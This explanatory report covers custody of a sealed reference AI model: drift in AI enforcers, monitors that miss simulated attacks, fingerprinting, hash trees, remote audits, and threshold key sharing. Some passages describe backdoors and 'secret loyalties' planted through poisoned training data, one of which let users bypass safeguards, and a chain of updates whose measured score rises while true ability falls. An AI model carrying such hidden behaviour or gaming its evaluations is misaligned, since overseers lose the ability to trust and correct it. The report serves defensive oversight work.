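# Custody of a Sealed Reference AI Model and Who May Unseal It

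## What a sealed reference model is for and what custody must protect

A sealed reference model is an approved artificial intelligence (AI) model that its holders keep unchanged so that people can later compare it with the AI systems in use. It is a computer file made up almost entirely of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or alter a copy. Sealing means encrypting the file so that no single party can open it, and unsealing is the authorised act of opening or running it. The custodians are the people or bodies that hold the stored file, a piece of the decryption key, or both. No complete arrangement of this kind appears to exist, so the evidence about how to run one comes from cryptography, AI companies' security practice, and institutions that already guard keys, samples and standards for other purposes.

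### Enforcers that change

The need for such an original is clearest where AI systems police other AI systems. "AI enforcers" here means AI systems that detect and stop others that break rules or copy themselves without permission. At full scale, they are still a proposal. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) discusses "policing agents" that would watch other systems in real time and intervene when behaviour crosses a set threshold, and warns that such agents may be prone to abuse. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that a monitoring agent is open to the same failures as the agents it monitors, and that those failures will have wide effects once people rely on it.

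The systems companies run today are narrower. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI's design has an AI monitor read the written reasoning of the company's agents and alert staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI. In a test with 40 simulated attacks, its monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

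Monitors like these miss things from their first day. A reference model addresses a later problem, which is that an enforcer that was good enough when people approved it may get worse afterwards. Drift is a gradual change in a deployed system's behaviour or values away from what was approved. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes it as building up over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with no detectable anomaly at any single step. The survey reports a simulation that found marked divergence after about 1,000 interactions, but treats that figure only as an order of magnitude. Drift can happen without any change to the weights. *Agent Drift* (2026) traces it to the context and shared memory that agents build up as they work. An enforcer whose weights still match the original exactly may therefore behave differently from it, so comparing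 files cannot replace comparing behaviour.

Suppose now that each new version of an enforcer only has to pass a comparison with the version before it, and that the comparison tolerates a loss of two points in a hundred. After ten versions the fleet can stand twenty points below where it began without having failed a check. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the general form. Let Q be the score on some ability that the operators want to protect, ε the loss they tolerate between the current reference and a new version, and ρ₁ to ρₖ the losses they tolerated each time they replaced the reference. Then

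Q(current version) − Q(original) ≥ −(ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ).

If nobody ever replaces the reference, the ρ terms vanish and the total loss stays within ε no matter how many versions follow. The bound holds at a chosen confidence level, and only if every comparison uses the same measure on the same mix of tasks. Lonkar supports the bound with a proof and a simulation but not a trial on real agents.

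*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) constructs a chain of updates in which an AI system's measured score rises every time while its true score falls. In a small version with ten tasks and a time limit, the first system can do all ten tasks, but too slowly, so it scores zero. Each update makes the system fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates, its test score has risen from zero to five, but it can do only five of the ten tasks. The chain is a mathematical construction and doesn't require anyone to cheat. It also shows a limit of reference models, because comparing the fifth update with the original under the same time limit would only confirm the apparent improvement. A test with more time would expose the loss, and if the original still exists, people can run that test on it too, even if nobody had thought of the test when they sealed the model.

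A checker can also share the faults of the system it checks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that an AI verifier trained on the same data as an agent is likely to accept the agent's plausible errors, and compares using synthetic data in such verification loops to "a photocopier of a photocopier". Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, add that revising an evaluator using outputs it previously selected may reinforce its blind spots.

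*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states as a proposition a logical limit that underlies these practical ones. Suppose two runs of a system leave exactly the same internal record, although the system has drifted in one and kept its goal in the other. A monitor that reads only the record must return the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about one of them, and adding more monitors that read the same record does not help. The paper gives the example of a bibliography, in which an invented reference and a real one can look alike and only a search of the literature separates them. The missing information has to come from outside, and the paper mentions authenticated identities, reliable labels and authorised specifications as possible sources. A sealed original could be another, and like those it would draw its authority from the people who approved it.

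How far real systems drift over many generations is less certain than the theory. Gong and colleagues caution that the well-known experiments on models whose behaviour shifts with training do not by themselves establish drift across successive updates. *SAHOO* (2026) comes closer by measuring a self-improving system against a fixed baseline on 189 tasks. On programming tasks, the average score rose from 0.672 to 0.795 and the system broke none of its constraints. On 63 truthfulness tasks, the average rose only from 0.678 to 0.704, with 170 constraint violations. Yet the average drift index on those tasks was 0.354, below the alarm threshold of 0.44. A baseline makes drift measurable, but an average can stay below the threshold even when the system breaks particular constraints.

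### Restarting an unchanged copy

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagined an early form of the remedy for whole brain emulations, which are hypothetical software copies of human minds. A police force would be staffed by copies of one saved state. Each officer would work only briefly before a fresh copy replaced it, so its values would have little time to shift. Shulman saw that the same method could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarianism.

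*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022; complete text also available from Forethought, 2023) makes the fuller proposal. The essay examines whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would let an institution hold to a chosen set of goals for a very long time. Written rules preserve goals poorly. For example, we can't find out from the Bible what its writers would have thought about dilemmas that later technology created. The essay proposes storing the goals as a mind instead, in the form of an AI system that has spent a long time learning from the institution's founders how they would want it to treat a wide range of awkward cases.

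When an unclear or high-stakes question comes up, the institution starts a copy of the sealed model and asks it. The copy has no working history during which its values could have changed, and it needs to learn only the facts relevant to the question. The choice and order of those facts can bias the answer, so the proposal is to start several copies, brief them differently and let them compare their conclusions.

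However, an original that knows nothing of the present cannot run the daily work. For short tasks, the institution can repeatedly reset the working system to a tested state. A system that must build up knowledge over months would lose that knowledge with every reset, so the proposal is to have less-changed systems check more-changed ones. In one of the essay's examples, an AI researcher studies a subject at length, and copies of it that have spent far less time on the subject must approve each new insight or design. An enforcer that has tracked one evasive network for half a year would be in the same position as the researcher. The less-changed checker may be unable to judge every action, but it could still block the catastrophic ones.

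All this depends on the distinction between preserving data and preserving values. Preserving data is close to a solved problem. If three copies of a file each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a wrong digit at a given place, and the errors are independent, a majority vote gets that digit wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, it does so about once in a hundred million. Better codes give the same protection with less storage. A fire or an earthquake can damage every copy in one machine at once, so the errors are no longer independent, which is why copies are kept far apart. But error correction guarantees only that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly. It doesn't stop a system's goals from changing as a result of correctly processing what it learns, because that involves no error. Finnveden and colleagues think this could happen if an AI system's goals are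 mixed in with its other habits of thought, as human values seem to be, or if the concepts in which it holds its goals shift their meaning. Freezing the original avoids the problem by stopping the learning, but the frozen model then depends on others for new information when it is asked to judge.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) comes closest to the question of custody. In its scenario, a dominant power trains an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, stores copies of the weights in several places, and reloads the original to check that the enforcing AGIs keep their initial goals as they learn. The essay compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and question them. It also applies the method to treaties between two countries. Who holds the original then becomes a pressing question, because either country could gain by tampering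 with it.

These arguments concern what would be feasible with technology that their authors expect, and they assume that someone can give an AI system the intended values in the first place. Under those assumptions, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate unwanted internal drift. Storage preserves a mistaken original just as well as a sound one, so Formation Research, a group that studies such lock-in, treats near-perfect digital preservation as a danger.

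### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Information security commonly divides protection into three goals. For a reference model, integrity means that the original is unaltered, confidentiality means that nobody uses or copies it without permission, and availability means that the people entitled to open it can do so when they need to. Without integrity, enforcers are judged sound against a corrupted standard. If the original is unavailable in a crisis, the less-changed systems cannot rely on it for support.

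Confidentiality matters, even though a standard exists to be consulted, because someone with a private copy of the model could misuse its capabilities. They could query it millions of times, search for harmful conduct it fails to flag, and train a rogue system to keep to that conduct. They could also retrain the copy to drop its restraints and use a capable policing system for other ends.

No simple way of keeping the file serves all three goals. Publishing the weights protects well against tampering and loss, because thousands of independent holders could compare their copies and no accident would destroy them all. But it gives up confidentiality completely and permanently, since nobody can recall a file that strangers have downloaded. If the only copy is on a disconnected machine in a vault, few people can steal or misuse it, but one fire can destroy it, and nobody could detect an insider's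 swap by comparing it with a second copy. Intermediate arrangements involve the same tradeoff, because each extra copy reduces the risk of loss but increases the risk of theft.

Encryption reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Custodians can spread encrypted copies widely because the file is useless without the key, but the same conflict then applies to the key. If one person holds it, that person can lose it or be forced to hand it over. If seven people each hold the whole key, any of them can open the model alone. Requiring all seven to take part prevents this, but lets any one of them block the unsealing.

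A public fingerprint helps with part of the integrity problem. It is a short number computed from the file in such a way that any change to the file produces a different number. Once the custodians publish it, anyone who can read the file can recompute the number and detect an alteration, without having kept a copy. The fingerprint does not protect against loss, because nobody can rebuild the file from it. Nor does it prevent misuse, since a stolen copy has the correct fingerprint, as does the genuine model when an official runs it for a forbidden purpose. A government or governing board can also get around the check without tampering with the file, by declaring a different model the original and publishing that model's fingerprint. Every later check against the new number will then succeed. People who kept the old number can prove that the standard changed, but whether they can do anything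 about it depends on who has the authority to recognise an original.

### A model with seven custodians

In a fictional example, a fleet of AI enforcers learns as it works, and its operators occasionally need to compare it with the model they first approved. That reference model takes up 2 terabytes, or about a trillion weights at two bytes each, and fits on a single portable drive. The operators encrypt it under one key and divide the key among seven custodians. Each custodian holds a key share, which is useless until it is combined with enough others. Under this 4-of-7 threshold, any four custodians can open the model together, but three cannot.

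Requiring four of the seven shares to open the file is a compromise between confidentiality and availability. If three custodians die, refuse or lose their shares, the remaining four can still open it, but three who conspire, or a thief who robs three, cannot. The threshold protects only the key. Someone who reaches every storage site can delete all the encrypted copies without holding any shares, so the custodians have to protect the file separately. While the model is running, its weights usually sit unencrypted in a machine's memory, where dividing the key doesn't protect them. The threshold also doesn't restrict why the model is opened, so any four custodians can combine their shares to sell a copy as easily as to investigate a drifting enforcer.

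## Recording and fingerprinting the original before it is sealed

Before the seven custodians encrypt their 2-terabyte model, they have to decide exactly what to seal. The weights alone are not enough to run the model, and the same weights can behave differently when the software or instructions around them change. To run the model the same way years later, people will need seven things.

| Part | What it contains |
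|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers, in the exact numerical format in which the approved model ran |
| Tokenizer | The table that splits text into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes |
| Model code | The program that combines the weights with the input |
| Runtime settings | Software versions, type of chip, division of work among chips, and the rule for choosing each token |
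| System prompt | The standing instructions that come before every conversation, with the template that arranges them |
| Test set | Questions, with the answers the approved model gave |
| Approval record | Who approved the model, what tests they ran, and how they intended it to behave |

A manifest is a file that lists a model's parts and records that they belong together. *Caleta* (Fisa, 2026) describes a small working example for models that run on a local computer. Its manifest records the model's name, source and licence, the exact size and fingerprint of the weights file, the program that will run it, and the settings. If the size or fingerprint does not match the manifest, the software does not start the model.

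Templates and configuration files need the same protection as the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that developers often sign only the weights or the packaged program, which leaves these files open to later changes. An attacker can then alter the system's behaviour without touching anything the signature covers. Signing the whole bundle, and verifying it when the model runs, prevents the attack the paper studies.

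A model's prompt template can distort comparisons of its answers. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that one Llama model's template inserts the current date into the system prompt. When their test runs spanned two calendar days, the share of prompts with differing answers rose by up to 37.6 percentage points in comparisons that otherwise showed no difference. They held the date constant, and custodians would have to do the same.

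Companies often convert a model's weights to less precise numbers to make it cheaper to run. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of converted models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. None recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it exactly. In a trial on four of the collections, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details and reproduced seven of eight converted files bit for bit. So if the approved enforcer ran in a converted format, the custodians should seal the converted file itself. If they also keep the more precise weights and the full conversion recipe, a later investigator can repeat the conversion and check that it produces the sealed file.

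The recorded answers help catch faults outside the files. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's serving software that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the model from choosing the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in answers to English questions. A fingerprint of the weights could not have revealed the bug. The custodians should keep at least some of the test questions secret, though, because someone who knew them could train a substitute model to give the recorded answers.

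### Why identical weights can give different answers

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of a machine that keeps three digits, so it adds 1230 and 23.4 and gets 1250 instead of 1253.4. Because of this rounding, the order of addition can change the total. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

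A language model performs an enormous number of additions for each token. The graphics processing units (GPUs) that run it split long sums into parts, and different types of GPU split them differently, which usually causes only tiny rounding differences in the results. But the model chooses a token by comparing scores, and when two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one it chooses. Everything the model writes afterwards is then based on a different text. Cooper and colleagues cite measurements by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which a model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across 12 set-ups.

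The same request can produce different answers on a single machine too. According to Thinking Machines, the main reason is that a server handles several requests at once, and the number of requests affects how it splits the sums. In a Thinking Machines experiment cited by Karvonen and colleagues, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers, although the software always picked the highest-scoring token. A difference between an enforcer's answer and the sealed model's is therefore weak evidence of drift until the custodians know how much the sealed model's answers vary when the same request is repeated.

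One remedy is to record the conditions so completely that a later run can repeat them exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) lists what a verifier needs to know: the hardware model, the exact weights, how the operator divided the work among chips, the software versions, and the number of requests in each batch. With all five fixed, repeated runs gave bit-identical results, except for some models that used one particular conversion routine. Results also matched between two GPUs of the same type from different cloud companies. But one major update of the software library changed the model's internal values by 1–5%.

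An original may have to outlast the chips it first ran on. Cankaya's emulator could replace those chips by imitating a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. Using a model with about 4 billion weights, it reproduced every bit of the tested calculations from four types of NVIDIA GPU. Nobody has shown this for a model with a trillion weights. An emulator is also slow, but custodians who need a few hundred answers a year could accept the delay. Cooper and colleagues instead fixed the order of addition in advance, and the parts of the model that do most of the arithmetic then gave identical results on three generations of GPU. Custodians who want to use such software must install it before approval, so that the recorded answers come from the same software that they seal.

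When exact agreement is impossible, the custodians need a threshold for how much disagreement to accept. Using the method of Karvonen and colleagues, they would first run the model many times on trusted machines, in every set-up they are willing to accept. They would compare each token the machine chooses with the one chosen by a trusted copy that uses the same random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. They would then score the size of each disagreement and average the scores over many tokens. The spread of these averages across the accepted set-ups is the normal variation, and the custodians would set the threshold at its edge.

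In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. From 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly whether someone had substituted a version with 4-bit weights. But each additional set-up the test accepts makes it less sensitive. For one of the larger models, accepting two types of GPU widened the normal range so much that a small change in how the software chose tokens became hard to detect.

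A tolerance can also let a deliberate change pass. Liu and Tsai tested tolerances on the weights of converted files and found that a small targeted change could alter a model's answer while all their measurements stayed within the normal range. They concluded that a verifier should rely on exact matching wherever possible. A verifier can always match a sealed model's files exactly, so only the comparison of answers should need a tolerance.

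### Hashes, signatures and hash trees

The fingerprint comes from a cryptographic hash function. A common one, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a 32-byte number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same number.

A digital signature connects the fingerprint to a person or organisation. In the usual procedure, described in *Sentry* (2025), the signer computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone who later receives the file computes its hash again and uses the signer's public key to check that the signature matches. Because the signer signs only the 32-byte hash, signing a 2-terabyte model takes no longer than signing a letter, although computing the model's hash takes longer.

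Fisa notes that a matching hash doesn't show who supplied the expected value. A signature does show this if the private key is safe, but the signed manifest may still contain false statements. Someone could also swap the file between the check and loading, which is a reason to do the check on the machine that will run the model.

Signatures protect only people who verify them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that a common specification for signing models now exists and that NVIDIA uses it to sign models in its catalogue. But operators who download the models still have to set up verification by hand.

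A sealed model needs two fingerprints. One covers the unencrypted package, and people can check it only when they unseal the model. The other covers the encrypted file, so a custodian can check a stored copy every month without any share of the key. The approvers should sign both fingerprints together and publish them in a log that allows new entries but no deletions. Liu and Tsai recommend such a log for the results of independent checks, so that a publisher cannot quietly delete a report of a mismatch.

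A single fingerprint shows that something in the file has changed but not where. For that, the custodians can build a hash tree:

1. They cut the 2-terabyte file into 500,000 pieces of 4 megabytes and compute the hash of each piece.
2. They add blank entries until the row has 524,288 hashes, which is 2¹⁹.
3. They join neighbouring hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which halves the length of the row.
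4. They repeat this until one hash is left. It takes 19 rounds, so the tree is 19 levels deep, and the last hash is called the root.

The custodians sign and publish only the root, which depends on every piece of the file. To prove that one piece belongs to the original, a custodian supplies the piece and the 19 neighbouring hashes on its path up the tree. The verifier hashes the piece, combines the result with the first neighbouring hash, hashes again, and repeats this with each remaining neighbour. The final result must match the published root. The 19 hashes are 32 bytes each, so the proof is 608 bytes, far smaller than the piece itself.

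The tree also lets custodians repair a damaged copy without replacing all of it. If two sites have different roots, their custodians compare the two hashes just below, follow the branch that differs, and find a damaged piece after 19 steps. They can then copy 4 megabytes from the good site instead of 2 terabytes. With a tree over the readable package, they could show an outsider the system prompt and prove that it belongs to the approved model, without revealing any weights.

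### Checking a stored copy from a distance

If a custodian in another country reports every month that the stored copy still has the correct fingerprint, the report proves very little, because a custodian who had lost the file could still repeat the published number. An auditor needs to ask a question that only someone with the file can answer.

*Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, describes a way to check that a holder still has the original file without moving it. Before handing the file over, the owner computes a tag for each piece and stores the tags with the file. The auditor later picks some pieces at random. The holder combines those pieces and their tags into one short answer, which the auditor checks against a small amount of stored data. The question and the answer are each little more than a thousand bits, however large the file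 is. A related technique, proof of retrievability, aims to show that the owner could get the whole file back.

How much damage a random check detects is a matter of simple probability. If a fraction p of the pieces is damaged and the auditor checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one damaged piece is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of the pieces are damaged, 459 checks give a 99% chance of finding damage. Ateniese and colleagues give almost the same figure, 460, for a file of 10,000 pieces. The number of checks needed barely depends on the total number of pieces, which makes the method attractive for very large models.

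Random spot-checking works poorly against small changes. If only one of the 500,000 pieces is wrong, an audit that checks 459 of them has less than a one in a thousand chance of finding it. Monthly audits for ten years would have about a 10% chance. To reach 99% in a single audit, the auditor would have to check 495,000 pieces. Yet one piece holds two million weights, and Ateniese and colleagues point out that changing a single bit may make an encrypted file useless.

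Error-correcting codes deal with this weakness. The owner adds extra pieces, computed from the others, so that anyone can rebuild the file when a small part is missing. If the code can repair damage to 1% of the pieces, any smaller damage is reversible, and a holder who does more will probably fail the next audit. Curtmola, Khan and Burns (2008), in *Robust Remote Data Checking*, add two conditions. The owner must apply the code before the file reaches the holder, because a dishonest holder can't be trusted to do it. The owner must also hide which pieces protect one another, or a holder could destroy one small group together with its backup. For reasonable settings, Ateniese and colleagues calculate that adding such a code reduces an attacker's chance of success from about one in a hundred to one in ten billion.

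The alternative is to read the whole file and compute every hash again, which catches even a one-bit change. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, say that hashing 100 gigabytes on an ordinary processor can take several minutes. At that rate, 2 terabytes would take an hour or more. That delay is a nuisance for a company that starts new servers all day, but a minor one for custodians who rehash once a month. An outside witness has to watch, or the custodian could again just repeat the published number. Frequent random remote checks and an occasional witnessed rehash would work well together.

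A 2026 proposal would make such checks public and routine for retired AI models. A company would register the file's fingerprint when it archives a model, then regularly post a short proof that it still holds the matching file. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the contents. The proposal's estimate for storing a package of several terabytes is a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with spare copies, well under 0.1% of the cost of training the model. Outsiders could also use the proofs to check promises to keep old weights, such as Anthropic's.

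The proposal acknowledges that a company could register a file containing only zeros, store it unchanged and pass every check. Only an independent auditor who has examined the file can connect the fingerprint with a real model. Even then, it may be hard to prove that the archived model is the one that customers used. For a sealed reference model, the auditor would have to run the recorded tests before encryption, watch the custodians encrypt that same package, and sign both fingerprints. The monthly proofs also don't test whether the key can be recovered, so they would still succeed if four of the seven custodians lost their key shares and nobody could open the model again.

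### Tampering before approval

An auditor at the sealing can confirm that the custodians sealed the approved model. It is harder to establish whether that model was sound, and the seal cannot show this. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish several kinds of corruption. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A secret loyalty would be more serious, because the model would work for an attacker's interests in many situations without needing a trigger. They think current models lack the abilities this would require, but that models may acquire them in the near future.

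Either kind of corruption could make the whole fleet of AI enforcers overlook one party's rogue systems. Comparing the enforcers with the original would not expose this, because the original would overlook the same systems.

The corruption could come from an insider or from someone who never enters the company. Banerjee and Aarne report an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The larger models did not need more documents, so the malicious share of their training data could be smaller. Banerjee and Aarne take this as a sign that a small number might be enough at any size. That is an extrapolation, since the reference model in the example has a trillion weights, nearly eighty times as many as the largest model in the experiment. Still, it would be unwise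 to assume that a huge training set reduces the danger. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher working alone got malicious text into the training data of DeepSeek's R1 model, which let users bypass its safeguards.

Filtering the training data gives only limited protection against malicious text. Banerjee and Aarne calculate an example in which a model is trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter removes 99.9% of the malicious text. The attacker then needs to supply a thousand times as much malicious text, but that is still only about 0.0003% of the training data.

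The custodians could have auditors examine the finished model. In a black-box audit, the auditors give the model many different inputs and study only its answers. Banerjee and Aarne think these audits are unlikely to find backdoors or secret loyalties, because testers would have to come across the right trigger or catch a model that was hiding its aims. In a white-box audit, the auditors examine the weights and the calculations inside the model, and can often find backdoors that behavioural tests miss. But white-box audits are expensive for very large models, and an attacker may design a backdoor to evade the known methods. A clean audit therefore means only that the auditors found nothing with the methods they used, and the approval record should list those methods so that later auditors know which ones remain untried.

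Audits may miss corruption, so the procedure before approval has to make corruption difficult to introduce. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several parties authorise a model before it goes into use, and that someone independent verify that it matches the version they authorised. They also want logs of who approved the model, what testing took place and what behaviour the approvers intended. These steps make it harder for one person to substitute a different model, but the approvers can still all approve a model with a flaw that none of them can see.

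They also recommend that companies periodically check the hashes of the models they are running against reference hashes, ideally through a hardware-protected channel. This would reveal if someone had replaced an approved enforcer with another model, but it works only when the weights are supposed to stay the same. An enforcer that learns by changing its weights will stop matching its reference hash after the first update, so its operators would have to register a new hash for each authorised version and compare that version's behaviour with the sealed original.

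During training the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest signing checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, and verifying them at each stage so that a swapped model would be noticed. A full record of every training step would give investigators more evidence, but would probably take too much storage. A practical compromise would be for custodians to seal a few signed checkpoints and a record of the training data with the original. If someone discovers a flaw years later, investigators could test the checkpoints to estimate when the flaw entered the model and which other models might share it.

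Custodians could also avoid depending on a single model. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers and use them to check each other's work. Custodians could similarly seal two originals from different companies and investigate whenever the two give different answers about a case. This protection would be weaker if both companies had trained on the same public text, since the same malicious documents could have been in both models' training data.

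## Dividing the key among several custodians

The custodians encrypt the model file once and divide only the key. A cipher such as AES-256, the strongest version of the US government's Advanced Encryption Standard, encrypts a file of any size with a 256-bit (32-byte) key. The usual method of division makes each piece as long as the secret, so each of the seven custodians has to guard only about 32 bytes. Dividing the 2-terabyte file itself would give them 14 terabytes to keep secret. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) points out that encrypting the key as well doesn't help, because the second key would then need protecting.

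Cutting the key into strips would be a poor way to divide it. If four custodians each held 8 of the 32 bytes, three of them together would have only 64 bits left to guess, a search that a large computing cluster could finish. Losing any one strip would also lock everyone out.

Physical locks can enforce a threshold, but clumsily. Under a 4-of-7 rule, there must be at least one lock for every group of three custodians that none of them can open. There are 35 such groups, so the cabinet needs 35 locks, and each custodian carries 20 keys. For a 6-of-11 rule, Shamir calculates 462 locks and 252 keys per person.

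### Shamir's scheme

Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. In Shamir's scheme, the "dealer" (the person or machine that divides the secret) hides the secret at the point where such a curve crosses the vertical axis and gives each custodian a different point on the curve. A small 3-of-5 example, with 11 as the secret, shows the procedure.

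1. The dealer chooses a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of custodians, here 17. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that the dealer keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17.
2. The dealer picks two random numbers between 0 and 16, here 5 and 3, and forms the polynomial q(x) = 11 + 5x + 3x².
3. The dealer computes q(1) to q(5). For instance, q(2) = 11 + 10 + 12 = 33, which leaves 16. The five shares are (1, 2), (2, 16), (3, 2), (4, 11) and (5, 9).
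4. The dealer gives one share to each custodian, then erases the secret, the two random numbers and any copies of the shares.

Any three custodians can now compute q(0), which is the secret. Each multiplies their share by a weight that depends only on who is present. The weight for custodian i is the product of j/(j − i) over the other custodians j who take part. For custodians 1, 2 and 3 the weights are 3, −3 and 1, so

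q(0) = 3 × 2 − 3 × 16 + 1 × 2 = −40,

and adding 51, which is three times 17, gives 11.

Suppose that only custodians 1 and 2 conspire. They know the values 2 and 16 but not the third share, y. By the same formula, the secret is 6 − 48 + y, which equals y + 9 modulo 17. If y is 2, the secret is 11; if y is 3, it is 12; and if y is 8, it is 0. Each of the 17 possible values of y gives a different secret, and all 17 are equally likely because the dealer chose the coefficients at random. The two custodians therefore know no more about the secret than a stranger does, and a faster computer would not help them.

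The remainders are essential to this. In ordinary arithmetic the two shares would be 19 and 33. Twice the first share minus the second equals the secret minus twice the coefficient of x². Here the result is 5, so the conspirators would know that the secret is odd. Working modulo a prime removes such clues. A real 256-bit key needs a prime larger than 2²⁵⁶, but the procedure is the same.

### False shares

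The scheme works only if everyone hands over the correct share. Suppose custodian 3 lies and submits 5 instead of 2. The formula then gives 14, and the file does not open. Custodian 3 knows that the submitted share was 3 too large and had a weight of 1, so the result is also 3 too large. If custodian 3 sees the result, they can subtract 3 to get the true secret, 11, and open the file, while the honest custodians still cannot.

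The custodians could at least detect a wrong key from the fingerprint of the readable package. If all seven members of the 4-of-7 group supplied shares and one share was false, they could try different sets of four, and 15 of the 35 sets would produce the right key. If only four custodians were present, they would have no other set to try.

A dealer can also cheat or make a mistake by handing out shares that do not lie on one curve. Different groups would then compute different keys, and they might discover this only in an emergency years later. Verifiable secret sharing lets each custodian check a share when it arrives. *REACTIVE*, a paper by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira on the trustees who hold the keys to electronic elections, describes the usual check, in which the dealer publishes the curve's coefficients in disguised form.

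In the small example, the dealer raises 8 to the powers 11, 5 and 3 and keeps the remainders after dividing by 103. The published numbers are 23, 14 and 100. Custodian 2, whose share is 16, makes two calculations, both modulo 103:

8¹⁶ = 13 and 23 × 14² × 100⁴ = 13.

The results agree because multiplying powers of 8 adds their exponents, and 11 + 5 × 2 + 3 × 4 leaves 16 modulo 17. A false share of 15 would have given 66. (The numbers 8 and 103 suit the example because 8¹⁷ leaves a remainder of 1, so exponents repeat every 17 steps.)

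Anyone can recover the secret in this small example by trying all 17 powers of 8. With much larger numbers, nobody has published a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer. But the published 23 is still a disguised copy of the secret, so custodians who use this check have replaced a secret that no computer could work out with one that is safe only as long as this mathematical problem remains hard to solve.

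### A key that nobody has held whole

Even a dealer who seems honest may keep a copy of the key. Custodians can do without a dealer by using distributed key generation, in which each custodian splits a random number of their own among the group. To do this, each picks a random polynomial and sends every other custodian one value of it. Each custodian then adds up the values received. The totals are shares of the key, which is the sum of all the random numbers, although nobody has calculated it.

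A small error in such a procedure can give one custodian the whole key. Benaloh and colleagues describe an attack on a version in which three custodians must all take part. One dishonest custodian waits for the others to publish their disguised numbers, then chooses a key for the whole group and publishes a value that cancels the others' contributions. The others' checks still succeed, even though the dishonest custodian knows the complete key. A published election protocol had this weakness, and its security proof did not cover the case. Belenios, a voting system whose designers cited that proof, was not vulnerable because it also requires each trustee to prove knowledge of their final share.

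The custodians can prevent the attack by committing to their numbers before anyone reveals them, or by proving that they know the secrets behind the numbers. The original design assumed an honest majority, with n at least 2k − 1. The 4-of-7 rule meets that condition exactly. If at most three custodians are dishonest, at least four honest ones check their shares, which is enough to expose the attack.

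Dividing the key gives a model only limited protection, because the machine that encrypts the file must hold a complete key while it does so. A common arrangement uses two layers. The custodians jointly create a public key, with which anyone can lock something, and a matching private key that exists only as shares. The sealing machine makes a random file key, encrypts the model with it, locks the file key with the public key, and erases the unlocked version. For a few hours, however, the unlocked file key exists beside the readable weights, and an insider who controlled the machine could copy the weights directly.

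### Replacing shares and custodians

A thief could steal one share this year and another five years later. To guard against this, the custodians can change the shares without changing the secret. They add a random polynomial whose value at zero is 0 to the original one. Each custodian contributes part of the new polynomial, so nobody knows the whole. If it is 7x + 4x² in the small example, the five shares change from 2, 16, 2, 11 and 9 to 13, 12, 8, 1 and 8. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 still recover 11. A thief with the old shares of custodians 1 and 2 and the new share of custodian 3 gets 0 and learns nothing about the secret.

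The old shares still work together, though. Anyone who still has the values 2, 16 and 2 can combine them to get 11, so refreshing protects the model only if the custodians destroy their old shares. Shamir remarks that a departing member's share counts as deleted only when that member can no longer access it either, but no one can prove that they have kept no copy of a 32-byte number.

If a custodian retires from the 4-of-7 group and the remaining six refresh their shares, the retired share does not work with the new ones. But if three serving custodians have secretly kept their old shares, they and the retired custodian can still open the model. It would be worse for each retiring custodian to hand the same share to a successor without a refresh, because after four had retired, they could open the model without any serving custodian if they had kept copies.

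The custodians can also re-encrypt the model under a new file key and destroy the old encrypted copies. The old key is then useless unless someone has kept an old copy, which is hard to rule out if the custodians have distributed copies widely.

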